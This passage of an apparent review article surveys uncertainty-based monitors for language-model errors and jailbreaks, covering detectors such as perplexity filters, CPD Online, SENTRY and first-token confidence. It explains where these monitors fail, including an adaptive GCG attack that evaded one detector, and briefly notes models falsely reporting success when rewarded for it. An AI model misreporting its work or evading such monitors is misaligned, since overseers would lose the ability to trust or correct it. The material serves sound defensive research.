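The two signals also overlap. Their average correlation was 0.67, and combining them added just 0.021 to the AUROC of first-token confidence alone. This makes sense for short answers, where the first token often determines which name the model will give, and it fits the theoretical expectation that indecision appears where the model chooses between answers. In an answer of several paragraphs, the model makes many choices, and the first word may determine none of them. Gabriel and Wang limit their claims to short answers, and they don't expect the score to catch falsehoods that the model considers highly probable.

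### Errors made with certainty

A model may be confidently wrong because it learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, excluded such cases by first testing whether the model could answer the question. They collected six answers to each question, one by always taking the most likely token and five with some randomness, and counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six were right.

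They then asked the known questions again in a different setting. One prompt imitates a child who needs help with a school project. Another tells a story, with deliberate misspellings, about two students who only need to pass a test. When the model answered wrongly in this setting, the researchers measured its certainty using the probability of the first answer token, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

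The number of errors that count as "certain" depends on the threshold for certainty. The researchers chose the threshold that minimized the number of wrong answers rated certain plus right answers rated uncertain, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Even at this threshold, between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain. These errors weren't random, since for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the certain errors under the two prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

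Training a model to follow instructions made the problem worse. About 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) addresses two possible objections, that six right answers to one prompt don't prove knowledge and that strange prompts cause strange errors. It uses 56 prompts that resemble ordinary requests, and it checks the knowledge test by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to change its output. Here, the added numbers pushed the activations away from those typical of wrong answers and toward those typical of right ones. Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21% of errors on known questions and 5 to 7% of errors on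 unknown ones. The difference supports the classification as a whole, but steering left most errors on known questions uncorrected, so the check can't confirm any individual case.

One of these errors came after a prompt to give truthful and meticulously accurate responses. Llama 3.1 8B normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but under this prompt it answered "Arctic fox".

With the ordinary prompts, models were certain in 9 to 43% of their errors on known questions. Across all the prompts tested, they got about 4 to 14% of known questions wrong. If a model errs on 5% of the questions it knows and is certain in a fifth of those cases, it is confidently wrong on 1% of the questions it knows. An entropy alarm would miss these errors unless its threshold also flagged many correct answers.

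Semantic entropy, which is computed from sampled answers, sometimes detects errors that first-token probability misses. For the base version of Mistral 7B, 18% of the errors on TriviaQA and 40% of those on Natural Questions (a collection of real search queries) counted as certain under first-token probability, compared with 11% and 20% under semantic entropy. Semantic entropy had no such advantage in the instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what companies deploy. There, 23% and 31% of errors counted as certain under semantic entropy, compared with 22% and 29% under first-token probability.

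These errors were easier to catch from the model's activations. *HACK* compared ways of deciding when a model should decline to answer. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, while a linear probe trained on right and wrong answers did almost as well on both. The probe improved when confident errors made up 65% of its training data, but it still missed many of them. Together with the comparison by Kossen and colleagues, these results show that a probe trained on errors can catch some that the model's certainty doesn't reveal, while a probe trained on uncertainty generalizes better to new subjects.

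### Errors that build on earlier errors

Confident errors can also build on earlier ones. In long answers, Chakrabarti found that unsupported claims had lower semantic entropy on average when they directly followed another unsupported claim. These were new claims rather than one falsehood repeated in every sample. The lower average suggests that an entropy alarm would catch fewer of them, but it doesn't give the alarm's recall at a fixed false positive rate.

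The paper's explanation involves a second, stronger model. Let p(x) be the probability that the model being monitored gives to a possible next token x, and q(x) the probability that the stronger model gives it. Their disagreement is

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln q(x)

If tokens are drawn from p, the average of δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q), and the average of its square splits into two parts:

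E[δ²] = KL(p‖q)² + Var(δ)

The variance is large when the two models assign similar probabilities to some candidates and very different probabilities to others. The divergence and the square root of the variance rose with entropy at the first unsupported claim, but they took three to five tokens to fall by half, much longer than entropy did. During that time, the model can assign a high probability to a continuation that the stronger model would give a low probability.

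Because the variance depends on q, no calculation that uses p alone can recover it. The missing information has to come from another source, such as a stronger model or a web search, as with the theorem on open questions by Tomov and colleagues. In Chakrabarti's experiments, changing the token probabilities to reduce the variance while holding the divergence fixed cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74%. The method requires running the stronger model alongside the first, so it is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical remedy.

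### Alignment training and repeated answers

Sampling methods work only if a model that hasn't learned the correct answer gives different answers across samples. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested whether this variation persists after alignment training. The main experiment sampled ten answers from Qwen3-14B to each of 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

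For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy was therefore zero whether the answer was right or wrong, and its AUROC was exactly 0.500. Token entropy, computed from a single answer, scored 0.603 on the same questions. On the remaining 60%, token entropy scored 0.587 and semantic entropy 0.572.

Token entropy held up better but was still a poor detector, scoring 0.599 over all 790 questions. The grading may explain part of this weakness, because the 3-billion-parameter model that judged the answers agreed only moderately with the benchmark's reference answers. Liu cites much higher published scores for two detectors that use activations, 0.877 for HALT and 0.899 for HalluShift. Those scores come from other experiments, so we can't attribute the difference to the signal alone.

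To see whether training causes the repetition, Liu compared models before and after it on 200 of the questions.

| Base model | Trained version | One group before training | One group after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B Instruct | 1.0% | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Two other trained models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B Instruct, gave a single group on 5.5% and 1.0% of the questions. Only one of the five trained models therefore showed the severe loss of diversity, so an operator would have to measure it for the model in use.

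For Zephyr, Liu could also measure token entropy at each stage of training. Its average fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after the model had learned to imitate good replies. It fell again to 0.776 after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. Liu concludes that training reduces variety between answers more than it reduces uncertainty about individual tokens. But Zephyr lost a third of its token entropy while its answers collapsed to one group on only 4% of questions, so these figures don't show how answer variety and token uncertainty are related in Qwen3, where the collapse was much worse. Qwen3's developers haven't released the intermediate versions needed to check.

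The 40% figure also depends on how Liu collected and grouped the answers. The main experiment cut answers off after 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit to 100 tokens reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 32% to 10%, and at 200 tokens it was 8%. Liu grouped answers by shared pairs of letters, so the groups reflect wording as well as meaning. Grouping by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) gave a share of 79% on the 790 questions. Grouping by mutual entailment, the criterion that Farquhar and colleagues use, gave only 6 to 9% on the 200-question subset.

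Even with entailment, semantic entropy had an AUROC of just 0.50 to 0.51 on that subset. A collapse to one group can't explain this directly, since it affected so few of the questions. Liu argues that the entailment models were too strict and treated paraphrases as different answers, which would add noise. Qwen3 may also repeat popular misconceptions about as consistently as it states facts, a kind of error that Farquhar and colleagues excluded from the start. With only 200 questions, the true AUROC could also be as high as about 0.59.

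### Scores that measure length

Token entropy avoids the problem of repeated answers, but it can simply measure how much the model wrote. On 500 grade-school math problems, Liu found that the highest token entropy in an answer identified errors with an AUROC of 0.724. The number of tokens in the answer had an AUROC of 0.849, and combining it with entropy raised that by only 0.002.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined this in more detail for DeepConf, a method that uses token confidence to choose among several attempts at a problem. DeepConf's confidence at one token is

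c = −(1/k) Σ ln pⱼ

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely candidates. The value is high when one candidate dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. DeepConf averages c over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the whole solution by the lowest average.

Mallappa used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to sample 16 solutions to each of 500 math problems, setting k to 20. Mallappa compared right and wrong solutions only within the same problem, so that a problem's difficulty couldn't affect the result. DeepConf's score had an AUROC of 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on grade-school problems, while preferring shorter solutions had AUROCs of 0.715 and 0.636. When Mallappa removed the part of DeepConf's score that length could predict, its AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, which is no better than chance.

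The reason is partly statistical, because the average is more likely to reach a low point somewhere in a longer solution. The model's confidence also drifts as it writes, too slowly for an average over 2,048 tokens to smooth out. Mallappa computed the score on the first 2,048 tokens of long solutions to the competition problems and then on the first 6,144, and the minimum fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the same tokens, which removes the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15.

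Only 31 of the competition problems and 96 of the grade-school ones had both right and wrong solutions. DeepConf's reported gains also come from much larger models, where the result may not hold. A score taken at a fixed position should also be less affected by answer length. Gabriel and Wang found only weak correlations between first-token confidence and answer length, from −0.11 to −0.25, and on PopQA the correlations nearly disappeared once they accounted for whether the answer was right.

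However, an agent's run can last many thousands of tokens, and a monitor that takes the maximum entropy over the whole run would tend to flag long runs. Mallappa recommends testing length alone as a baseline and reporting AUROC with the effect of length removed. Few other results on token entropy include such a check, so some of the reported signal may reflect length.

### Uncertainty lost between agents

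When several agents share a task, one agent may not pass its uncertainty on to the next. Suppose an agent has to find Maria Lopez's account, and two accounts have that name. It gives one a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45, for an entropy of 0.69 nats, and passes the first account number to a second agent that issues refunds. The second agent copies the number into its tool call with almost no entropy, because the number is in its instructions. A monitor that covers only the second agent would register the refund as a confident action.

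Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that this loss is built into the way agents exchange work. A tool call, search query or database field holds one choice, so a near tie and a firm decision can produce identical messages. The next agent can look for signs of trouble, such as a search result that doesn't fit the question, but it can't reconstruct the alternatives the first agent nearly chose.

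One paper proposes that when one agent sends a message to another, it should attach information from its activations. The researchers sampled several answers from a small Qwen model to questions that require combining facts, grouped the answers by meaning and labeled each question by how much its answers disagreed. A recipient could recover that label better from activations than from the answer alone, a single confidence score or a written statement of uncertainty. In a separate comparison across several models, passing on an uncertainty signal made the recipients less overconfident.

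The experiment shows that a message can preserve uncertainty. It doesn't show that the uncertainty identifies errors, because the labels came from the first model's own disagreement, and a confident mistake would still be marked as confident. Passing activations also requires access to the models' internals and a recipient that can use them, which rules out many systems that combine models from different companies. A single score is easier to pass on, and it would have been enough to flag Maria Lopez's refund for a check.

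### From wrong facts to unintended conduct

Some of this should apply to conduct as well as facts. If an assistant that has hit a tool error could either admit it or claim success, sampled replies will disagree. The probability of the first word that commits it to one or the other may show this with less computation, and a probe on the prompt might predict the disagreement before the assistant acts. The problems with length and with messages between agents also apply to conduct.

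Uncertainty indicates error on quiz questions because a model tends to repeat an answer it knows and to vary its guesses when it doesn't know. This reason doesn't carry over to unintended behavior, which need not come from a lack of knowledge. A model rewarded in training for reporting success may report it in every sample, even when it has failed, and a persuasive jailbreak may make compliance nearly certain. Farquhar and colleagues excluded lies told for reward from their claims, so the success of semantic entropy on trivia is not evidence that it would detect such lies.

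Disagreement between replies is also a weaker warning sign for conduct than for factual errors, because many different replies may be acceptable, as with open questions. Semantic entropy does not measure whether replies are harmful, though some jailbreak probes learn a safety-weighted version of it. The advantage that Kossen and colleagues found for uncertainty probes on new subjects is therefore hard to extend to conduct. Their probes did not need correctness labels because uncertainty was a good proxy for error. Using uncertainty as a proxy for harmful compliance or deception would need separate evidence.

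Errors are also far more common in these tests than departures should be in a deployed assistant. In Gabriel and Wang's experiments, the models got 58% of the questions wrong on average. A signal with their mean AUROC of 0.820 would catch about 15% of bad cases at a 1% false positive rate, assuming the scores of good and bad cases follow bell curves of equal width. About 95% of its alarms would be correct if 58% of answers were wrong, but only about one in 660 would be correct if one conversation in 10,000 contained a departure.

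## Jailbreak experiments using output probabilities

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreak experiments test whether uncertainty signals can detect bad behavior as well as factual errors.

Some of these experiments measure how unusual the prompt is, using the probabilities the model assigns to the prompt's tokens. Others measure how uncertain the model is when it begins to answer. The first measure can be high when the second is low, because a model may confidently refuse a very unusual prompt. A monitor that scores only the prompt therefore also flags jailbreak attempts that the model refuses, even though the model has not left its intended behavior in those cases.

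### Perplexity filters

The first detectors of this kind were developed in response to GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack from 2023 that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. GCG repeatedly changes the string to make a compliant answer more probable. It doesn't require the string to be readable, so the result usually looks like gibberish.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas proposed filtering out prompts with high perplexity. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that nearly 90% of Alon and Kamfonas's GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Some harmless prompts also have high perplexity, so Alon and Kamfonas added a classifier that uses both perplexity and prompt length. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain and colleagues tested a simpler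 filter that flags any prompt with a higher perplexity than every request in a standard list of harmful requests.

Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, tested the simpler filter on Llama 2 7B. They used only attacks that a guard model, Llama Guard, had confirmed as successful. The filter caught 98.6% of GCG prompts but none of the 300 prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable text. It wrongly flagged 0.25% of everyday instructions and 3.55% of factual questions. These harmless prompts were not especially hard and were not used to set the threshold.

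In the same experiment's tests on Vicuna 13B, the filter again missed every AutoDAN prompt but caught all 150 prompts from PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request until it works. The PAIR result is puzzling because PAIR prompts are fluent, and Candogan and colleagues list PAIR among the attacks that avoid perplexity filters.

Pratap and colleagues audited six defenses and found that perplexity filtering missed fluent attacks entirely. Perplexity may still be useful alongside a guard model, but on its own it detects mainly one style of attack.

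### Changes in entropy along the prompt

Perplexity averages over the whole prompt, so a normal request can hide an abnormal ending. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) instead introduces CPD Online (for "change-point detection"), a detector that tracks the model's next-token entropy as it processes the prompt to find the point where the text changes.

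The model first reads the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before every user message. CPD Online records the entropy at each token of the system prompt and computes the median, μ. It also computes a scale, σ, from the typical distance between these entropies and their median. For each token t of the user's message, it then converts the entropy Hₜ into

zₜ = (Hₜ − μ) / σ

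and updates a running total that starts at zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ)

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Entropies below the median reduce W, but never below zero, so W falls back after a brief spike in entropy and keeps growing during a sustained rise.

Suppose μ is 2 nats, σ is 1 nat and the threshold is 4. If the user's first seven tokens have entropies of 1.0, 2.5, 1.2, 3.2, 2.9, 3.5 and 3.1 nats, the running total is 0, 0.5, 0, 1.2, 2.1, 3.6 and then 4.7. The detector raises the alarm at the seventh token and, because the total was last zero at the third, estimates that the attack began at the fourth.

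Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the method on 1,012 harmless prompts and 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack methods, including GCG. On Llama 2 7B, CPD Online had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.46 for plain perplexity. But they had selected the harmless prompts to match the perplexities of three attacks designed to be fluent. Plain perplexity was therefore bound to score near 0.5, so its 0.46 isn't evidence of how it would do on ordinary traffic.

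Windowed perplexity is a fairer comparison. It divides the prompt into short blocks and scores the prompt by the highest average negative log probability of any block. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.77 on Llama 2 7B. Across six open models, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 for CPD Online and from 0.77 to 0.91 for windowed perplexity, which did better on Vicuna 7B.

Most of the improvement comes from the running total rather than from entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues accumulated each token's negative log probability instead of entropy, the AUROC on Llama 2 7B rose from 0.88 to 0.92. Negative log probability measures how improbable the user's actual words are, as perplexity does.

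The paper reports no check that the attacks succeeded, so the experiment tests whether the detector recognizes attack suffixes, not whether it recognizes a model leaving its intended behavior. The harmless prompts were multilingual questions and general instructions. They had high perplexity but were not chosen to resemble dangerous requests. The researchers set each threshold on four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

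Even so, false alarms were common. In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, with harmless prompts again matched to attacks in perplexity, CPD Online had 84% recall at a 29% false positive rate. Its lead over windowed perplexity disappeared when the researchers set the threshold on data that excluded one type of attack and then tested on that type. That comparison somewhat favored windowed perplexity, because they picked its best window size for each test after seeing the results.

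Because CPD Online raises so many false alarms, it makes more sense as a way to decide when to call a guard model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated this with 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) contained attacks. The first version of Llama Guard, applied to every prompt, had a recall of 85% and a precision of 77%. When it received only prompts with a high enough CPD Online score, it ran 42% less often, with a recall of 82% and a precision of 81%. With the second version of Llama Guard, the reduction in runs was 34%. The researchers picked the score thresholds from results on the same prompts, so the reductions could be smaller on new traffic.

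Alshaalan and Rodrigues also observe that plainly harmful requests have entropies similar to those of the system prompt and harmless requests. A plainly harmful request with no suffix attached could therefore skip the guard model that would have recognized it.

### Confidence in the first token

All of these methods score the prompt. Measuring hesitation requires the answer, and probably its first few tokens if the theory of refusing and complying modes is right. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses only the first token.

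Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection, measures the probability of the most likely first token. A language model initially gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, zᵢ, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Free Jailbreak Detection divides the scores by a number called the temperature, τ, before the conversion:

confidence = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The method flags the prompt if the confidence is below a threshold. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, which helps when a model is nearly certain about everything. It can also change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. Chen and colleagues give the example of a prompt with scores of 10, 9 and 1 and another with scores of 10, 8 and 8. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79 at a temperature of 1, but 0.62 and 0.58 at a temperature of 2.

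The method also puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the user's prompt. This raises confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks drawing so much of the model's attention that the instruction has less effect. The detector needs no extra model runs, and it added about two seconds to a batch that normally took 394 seconds.

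They tested six open models on several attacks, mixed with equal numbers of harmless prompts. The rates below are for AutoDAN attacks.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 13% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 68% | 23% |
| Vicuna 13B | 95% | 12% |
| Guanaco 7B | 82% | 19% |
| Guanaco 13B | 87% | 44% |

On Llama 2 7B, a perplexity filter had the same recall but a false positive rate of 30%. GradSafe, which analyzes the model's gradients, had 81% recall and a false positive rate of 16%. SmoothLLM, which has the model answer ten randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote, had 66% recall, but Chen and colleagues assumed that it had no false positives. Candogan and colleagues measured them for the same version of SmoothLLM on Llama 2 7B. On two sets of harmless prompts, the false positive rates were 58% and 91% when the vote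 relied on stock refusal phrases, and zero on both when it relied on Llama Guard.

Even with the better results in the table, a reviewer would have too many false alarms to check. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a 13% false positive rate would give about 130,000 of them.

The test conditions were also fairly easy. The harmless prompts came from ordinary conversations, reasoning exercises and language tests, so none had to resemble a dangerous request. Chen and colleagues used a check for refusal wording to keep only successful Cipher attacks, but they mention no such check for the AutoDAN prompts. They chose the temperature on training data but describe no separate data for choosing the threshold behind the recall figures.

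In another version, Chen and colleagues replaced the handwritten instruction with one learned from harmless prompts and examples of GCG and AutoDAN attacks. On Vicuna 7B, this raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.997 for AutoDAN and from 0.86 to 0.93 for Cipher, which was not in the training data. This version needs labeled jailbreaks for training, so it is partly a behavioral classifier.

### A classifier trained on output probabilities

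Candogan and colleagues rely on labeled jailbreaks from the start. They noticed that the first answer token usually has one or two likely candidates after a harmless prompt, and more after a jailbreak. Their method, Single-pass Detection, takes the negative log probabilities of the 50 most likely candidates at each of the first five positions in the answer. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of points, then uses these 250 numbers, rather than a threshold on entropy, to separate successful attacks from harmless prompts.

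For Llama 2 7B, the detector was trained on 200 attacks and 400 harmless prompts. It caught 99.75% of 800 new GCG prompts and all 300 new AutoDAN prompts, and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 harmless prompts. On Vicuna 13B, it caught 99% of GCG prompts, 96% of AutoDAN prompts, 79% of PAIR prompts and 84% of a small set of persuasive prompts, but wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless prompts.

| Method on Llama 2 7B | GCG recall | AutoDAN recall | False positives, instructions | False positives, questions | Seconds per prompt |
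|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass Detection | 99.75% | 100% | 0.25% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Perplexity filter | 98.6% | 0% | 0.25% | 3.55% | 0.39 |
| Model judges its own answer | 99.1% | 100% | 30.5% | 20.5% | 1.3 |
| RA-LLM (votes over altered prompts) | 99.25% | 100% | 23.75% | 54.9% | 4.1 |

The experiment included only attacks that Llama Guard judged successful, and the researchers fitted the classifier on prompts that were not in the test set. But they had attached the same GCG suffixes to several requests and split the prompts at random, so some suffixes may have appeared in both the training and test sets. That would make the test easier than one with new suffixes.

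The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and factual questions. When Candogan and colleagues tried the detector on programming tasks, which it had not been trained on, it flagged 67.6% of them on Vicuna but 0.2% on Llama 2. Adding harmless examples, including 200 programming tasks, to the training data cut the rate on Vicuna to 8.6%. An operator would therefore need to train the detector on harmless examples of every common kind of request.

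The opening that GCG and AutoDAN aim for, such as "Sure, here is", doesn't trigger the detector by itself. Candogan and colleagues tested this by telling Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless prompts with those words, which it usually did. The false positive rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%.

They also tried replacing the 250 numbers with activations from the model's final layers. On Vicuna, false positives fell from about 12% to 0.25% or less, and recall improved on every attack except the persuasive prompts. The output probabilities had evidently lost some useful information, which is a reason to look inside the model. Methods that measure entropy in the middle layers also do this.

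Both 2025 papers test an attacker who knows about the detector. Chen and colleagues adapted GCG to evade Free Jailbreak Detection on Vicuna 7B, and the AUROC fell to 0.48. Prompts they optimized the same way against other models left the AUROC at about 0.9. Candogan and colleagues adapted GCG to keep Llama 2's output probabilities close to those for harmless prompts. The adapted attack never succeeded within 500 steps, while ordinary GCG usually needed 20 to 300. These results are compatible, because Llama 2 is harder to jailbreak than Vicuna, matching a whole distribution is harder than raising one probability, and a better attack might still succeed.

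### Weighting tokens by importance

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, avoid training on attacks. Their system, SENTRY, has the model write ten tokens, always choosing the most likely one, and gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. It estimates a token's importance by removing it and measuring how much the sentence changes:

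rᵢ = 1 − |similarity(sentence, sentence without token i)|

The similarity comes from comparing the average word embeddings of the two versions. SENTRY then divides each rᵢ by the total to get a weight wᵢ and computes

score = −Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the token that the model wrote. Rubenbauer and colleagues call this entropy, but it doesn't use the rest of the distribution. With equal weights, it would be the logarithm of the answer's perplexity.

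Suppose nine tokens each have a probability of 0.95 and one has a probability of 0.3. With equal weights, the score is 0.17. If the improbable token is the key word in the sentence and gets half the total weight, the score is 0.63.

SENTRY also searches the ten tokens for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". If it finds none and the score is above a threshold, it reports a possible successful attack.

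The main experiment used 50 prompts in each of three categories: harmless prompts, harmful requests, and harmful requests inside a jailbreak. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores in each category. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The experiment used Llama Guard 3-1B, a small guard model, for comparison.

| Model | Harmless | Harmful, no jailbreak | Jailbreak | SENTRY F1 | Llama Guard F1 |
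|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | – | – |

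On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught every successful jailbreak, with a precision of 0.72. Without the importance weights, recall was the same but precision fell to 0.53. Llama Guard had a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.86, but it received answers of only ten tokens, which may end before anything harmful appears. The comparison therefore tests early warning and doesn't show how the two would perform on complete answers.

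SENTRY failed on Vicuna, where jailbreaks scored slightly lower than harmless prompts and recall was 0.33. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, since a model that rarely refuses should show little uncertainty. None of the 50 jailbreak attempts worked on Falcon3, so there were no successful jailbreaks to detect.

Another test used 600 prompts based on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. Its harmless prompts were the hardest in any of the four studies. SENTRY's F1 for jailbreaks was 0.77 to 0.82 on the four Llama models and Mistral, compared with 0.05 to 0.54 for Llama Guard. SENTRY's F1 was lower on Vicuna (0.59) and Falcon3 (0.35).

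Only jailbreaks that the model answered counted as attacks, but the keyword check used to identify them is crude. Rubenbauer and colleagues mention that a model sometimes begins with the phrase an attacker demands and then refuses, and a ten-token answer could end before the refusal. They also consider the check unreliable for Mistral and Vicuna, which have no standard refusal phrase.

SENTRY's threshold was the 75th percentile of the scores of the same harmless prompts it was tested on, so it flags about a quarter of them by design. It may flag a larger share of other harmless prompts. On Llama 3 8B, the 75th percentile was 0.21 for the original 50 harmless prompts. Among prompts the model had agreed to answer from a larger collection, the middle half of the scores averaged 0.24, so a threshold of 0.21 would probably flag more than half of those prompts.

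The bigger problem is that all 50 jailbreaks used one template with different requests inserted. For most models, the template includes instructions to write in an invented code and avoid many common words. Such instructions could make any answer less predictable, and the experiment can't rule this out because it didn't test harmless requests in the same template. On the DeepSeek model, the 25th and 75th percentiles of the jailbreak scores were both 0.81, which suggests that it began many of its answers in exactly the same way.

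The results for harmful requests without a jailbreak support the same conclusion. The keyword check counted Mistral as complying with 62% of these requests and the DeepSeek model with 94%, yet the average scores for these requests were nearly as low as for harmless prompts. The check probably overstates compliance, especially for a reasoning model that may generate more than ten tokens of reasoning before refusing. But if even half of the answers counted as compliant were real departures from intended behavior, the score reflected the jailbreak template much more than harmful compliance.

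### Why the direction of the effect changes

Vicuna's low SENTRY scores fit a wider pattern. Chen and colleagues also tested first-token confidence without the added instruction. Their detector treats low confidence as a sign of a jailbreak, so an AUROC below 0.5 means that confidence tended to be higher for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts.

| Attack and method | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
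|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, no instruction | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| AutoDAN, with instruction | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Cipher, no instruction | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Cipher, with instruction | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

This fits the theory of modes, in which a jailbreak that nearly always works leaves little indecision. Suppose the most likely first token has a probability of 80% for a typical harmless prompt. A jailbreak that makes "Sure" 55% likely lowers confidence, but one that makes it 97% likely raises it. AutoDAN and GCG search for prompts that make a compliant opening more probable, so they should often raise confidence on models with weak safety training.

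On Vicuna 7B, low confidence was a good sign of Cipher attacks, but high confidence was a good sign of AutoDAN attacks, so reversing the detector for this model wouldn't solve the problem. Adding one short instruction made low confidence the better sign of both. Editing the system prompt might therefore change how well the detector works, or even whether low or high confidence indicates an attack.

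Results also depend on whether a study includes failed attacks. Refusals are formulaic, so models usually produce them with low uncertainty. In the SENTRY experiment, Falcon3 refused all 50 jailbreaks, and its average score was 0.09 on them and 0.21 on harmless prompts. A study that includes failed attacks could therefore find that jailbreaks reduce uncertainty, even when successful attacks increase it on the same model.

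Jailbreak prompts can also have either higher or lower perplexity than ordinary prompts. Cipher prompts are more predictable than ordinary ones because they have a fixed format with worked examples. When Chen and colleagues used high perplexity to detect them, the AUROC was 0.01 to 0.03, so a filter for unusually low perplexity would have caught nearly all of them.

Single-pass Detection avoids the problem because its classifier learns from examples which patterns of probability go with attacks on a given model. But these patterns are specific to the type of attack. When Candogan and colleagues trained it for Vicuna with GCG as the only attack, it caught 98% of GCG prompts, 5% of PAIR prompts and no AutoDAN prompts. With AutoDAN as the only attack, it caught 98.5% of AutoDAN prompts and no GCG or PAIR prompts. Training on PAIR did help it catch 84% of the persuasive prompts, which also come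 from a language model. If every successful jailbreak made the model uncertain in the same way, a detector trained on GCG should have caught at least some AutoDAN prompts.

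## Jailbreak experiments using internal signals

Candogan and colleagues' classifier raised far fewer false alarms on Vicuna when it used activations instead of output probabilities. A model's layers may therefore hold evidence of a jailbreak that disappears before the model picks a word. Several groups have looked for this evidence by measuring uncertainty inside the model or by training probes on harmful and harmless prompts.

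### The logit lens

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (Llama 3.1 8B has 32). After the last layer, it multiplies the token's activations by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. This gives the raw scores, called logits, which the softmax function then turns into next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the activations of an earlier layer:

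p⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(W h⁽ˡ⁾)

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of activations at layer l, and W is the matrix the model normally applies after the last layer. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. It is a rough estimate, because training fits W to the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, use the lens to follow entropy along a prompt. At each of eight evenly spaced layers, they compute the entropy of the predicted next token after every token of the prompt, which takes one run of the model. They then reduce each sequence of entropies to single scores. Some scores measure its level, such as the average, and others measure its trend. Monotonicity is the share of steps between neighboring tokens in which entropy moves in the direction typical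 of harmful prompts. Kendall's τ compares every pair of tokens, not just neighbors:

τ = (pairs where entropy rises − pairs where it falls) / all pairs

For example, the entropies at a middle layer after the six words "How do I pick a lock" might be 6.1, 5.4, 5.6, 4.2, 3.9 and 3.1 nats. The average is 4.7. If entropy typically falls over harmful prompts, monotonicity is 0.8, because entropy falls in four of the five steps. The later value is lower in 14 of the 15 pairs, so τ is −0.87. Reversing the order would leave the average at 4.7 but change monotonicity to 0.2 and τ to +0.87.

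### Entropy trends in the middle layers

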